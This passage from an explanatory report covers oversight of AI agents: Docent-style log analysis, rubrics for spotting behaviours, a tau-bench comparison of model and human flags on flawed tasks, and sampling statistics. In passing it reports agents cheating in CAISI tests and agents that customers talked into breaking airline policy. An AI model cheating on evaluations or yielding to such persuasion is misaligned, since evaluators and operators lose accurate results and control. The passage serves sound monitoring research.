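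The study had 24 wrong results in each condition, too few to detect a modest improvement. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to check less carefully in everyday use.

### Reading thousands of runs

Supervisors often need to know how a whole set of runs went, but no interface makes it practical to read thousands of them. Models now do much of the reading in log analysis, the systematic study of records of these runs. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, works in two stages, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. A model reads each run separately and looks for one behaviour, such as an attempt to open a file that doesn't exist. A later step groups the findings by cause.

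The reading model needs a precise description of what to look for. People disagree about what counts as flattery or cheating, as the Transluce talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* points out. Docent therefore helps the user turn a loose description into a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a run shows the behaviour. Transluce also lets people record their own labels for particular runs to compare with the model's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used similar tools to find agents cheating in its tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends repeatedly revising and validating such a procedure.

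Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give an example from the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, where they suspected that faults in the test caused some of the failures. Under their rubric, a model first checked whether the agent in a failed run had clearly broken the airline's policy or ignored the customer's request. If the agent had done neither, the model looked for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. The model had to cite evidence from the run.

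The researchers then checked all 50 tasks themselves and judged 25 to be flawed. The next table compares their labels with those of the two models and of an earlier Amazon team that checked the same tasks by hand.

| Who checked | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

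The models missed little but raised more false alarms than the other team of people. They are therefore useful for narrowing down what a person has to read, but much less useful for making the final decision. Requiring both models to agree wouldn't have eliminated the false alarms, because both flagged the same 29 tasks and at most 23 of those were flawed.

The models may have missed more flaws than the researchers counted. The researchers saw the models' flags before making their own checks, which made them more likely to overlook a flaw that both models had missed. Excluding the 25 flawed tasks raised the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

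In the same runs, a model also checked for cases where a customer had talked the agent into breaking the policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke it this way about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two had similar success rates, so a supervisor who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a rubric on runs that weren't used to write it, and having people label a sample of the runs the model flagged and a sample of those it didn't. This gives bulk reading an advantage over reviewing a single run, because the supervisor can measure how often the model is wrong instead of guessing how far to trust it. The two samples aren't equally informative, though. Suppose a model reads 10,000 runs and flags 200. People check 50 of the flagged runs and find that 40 are faulty, which suggests that about 160 of the 200 are faulty. They then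 check 100 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find no faults.

Finding no faults in a sample of 100 unflagged runs still allows a fault rate of up to 3.6%, the same limit as for false alarms in the refund test. About 350 faulty runs could therefore remain among the 9,800, in which case the model found fewer than a third of all faulty runs. To show that it found at least 80%, people would have to read roughly 900 unflagged runs without finding a fault.
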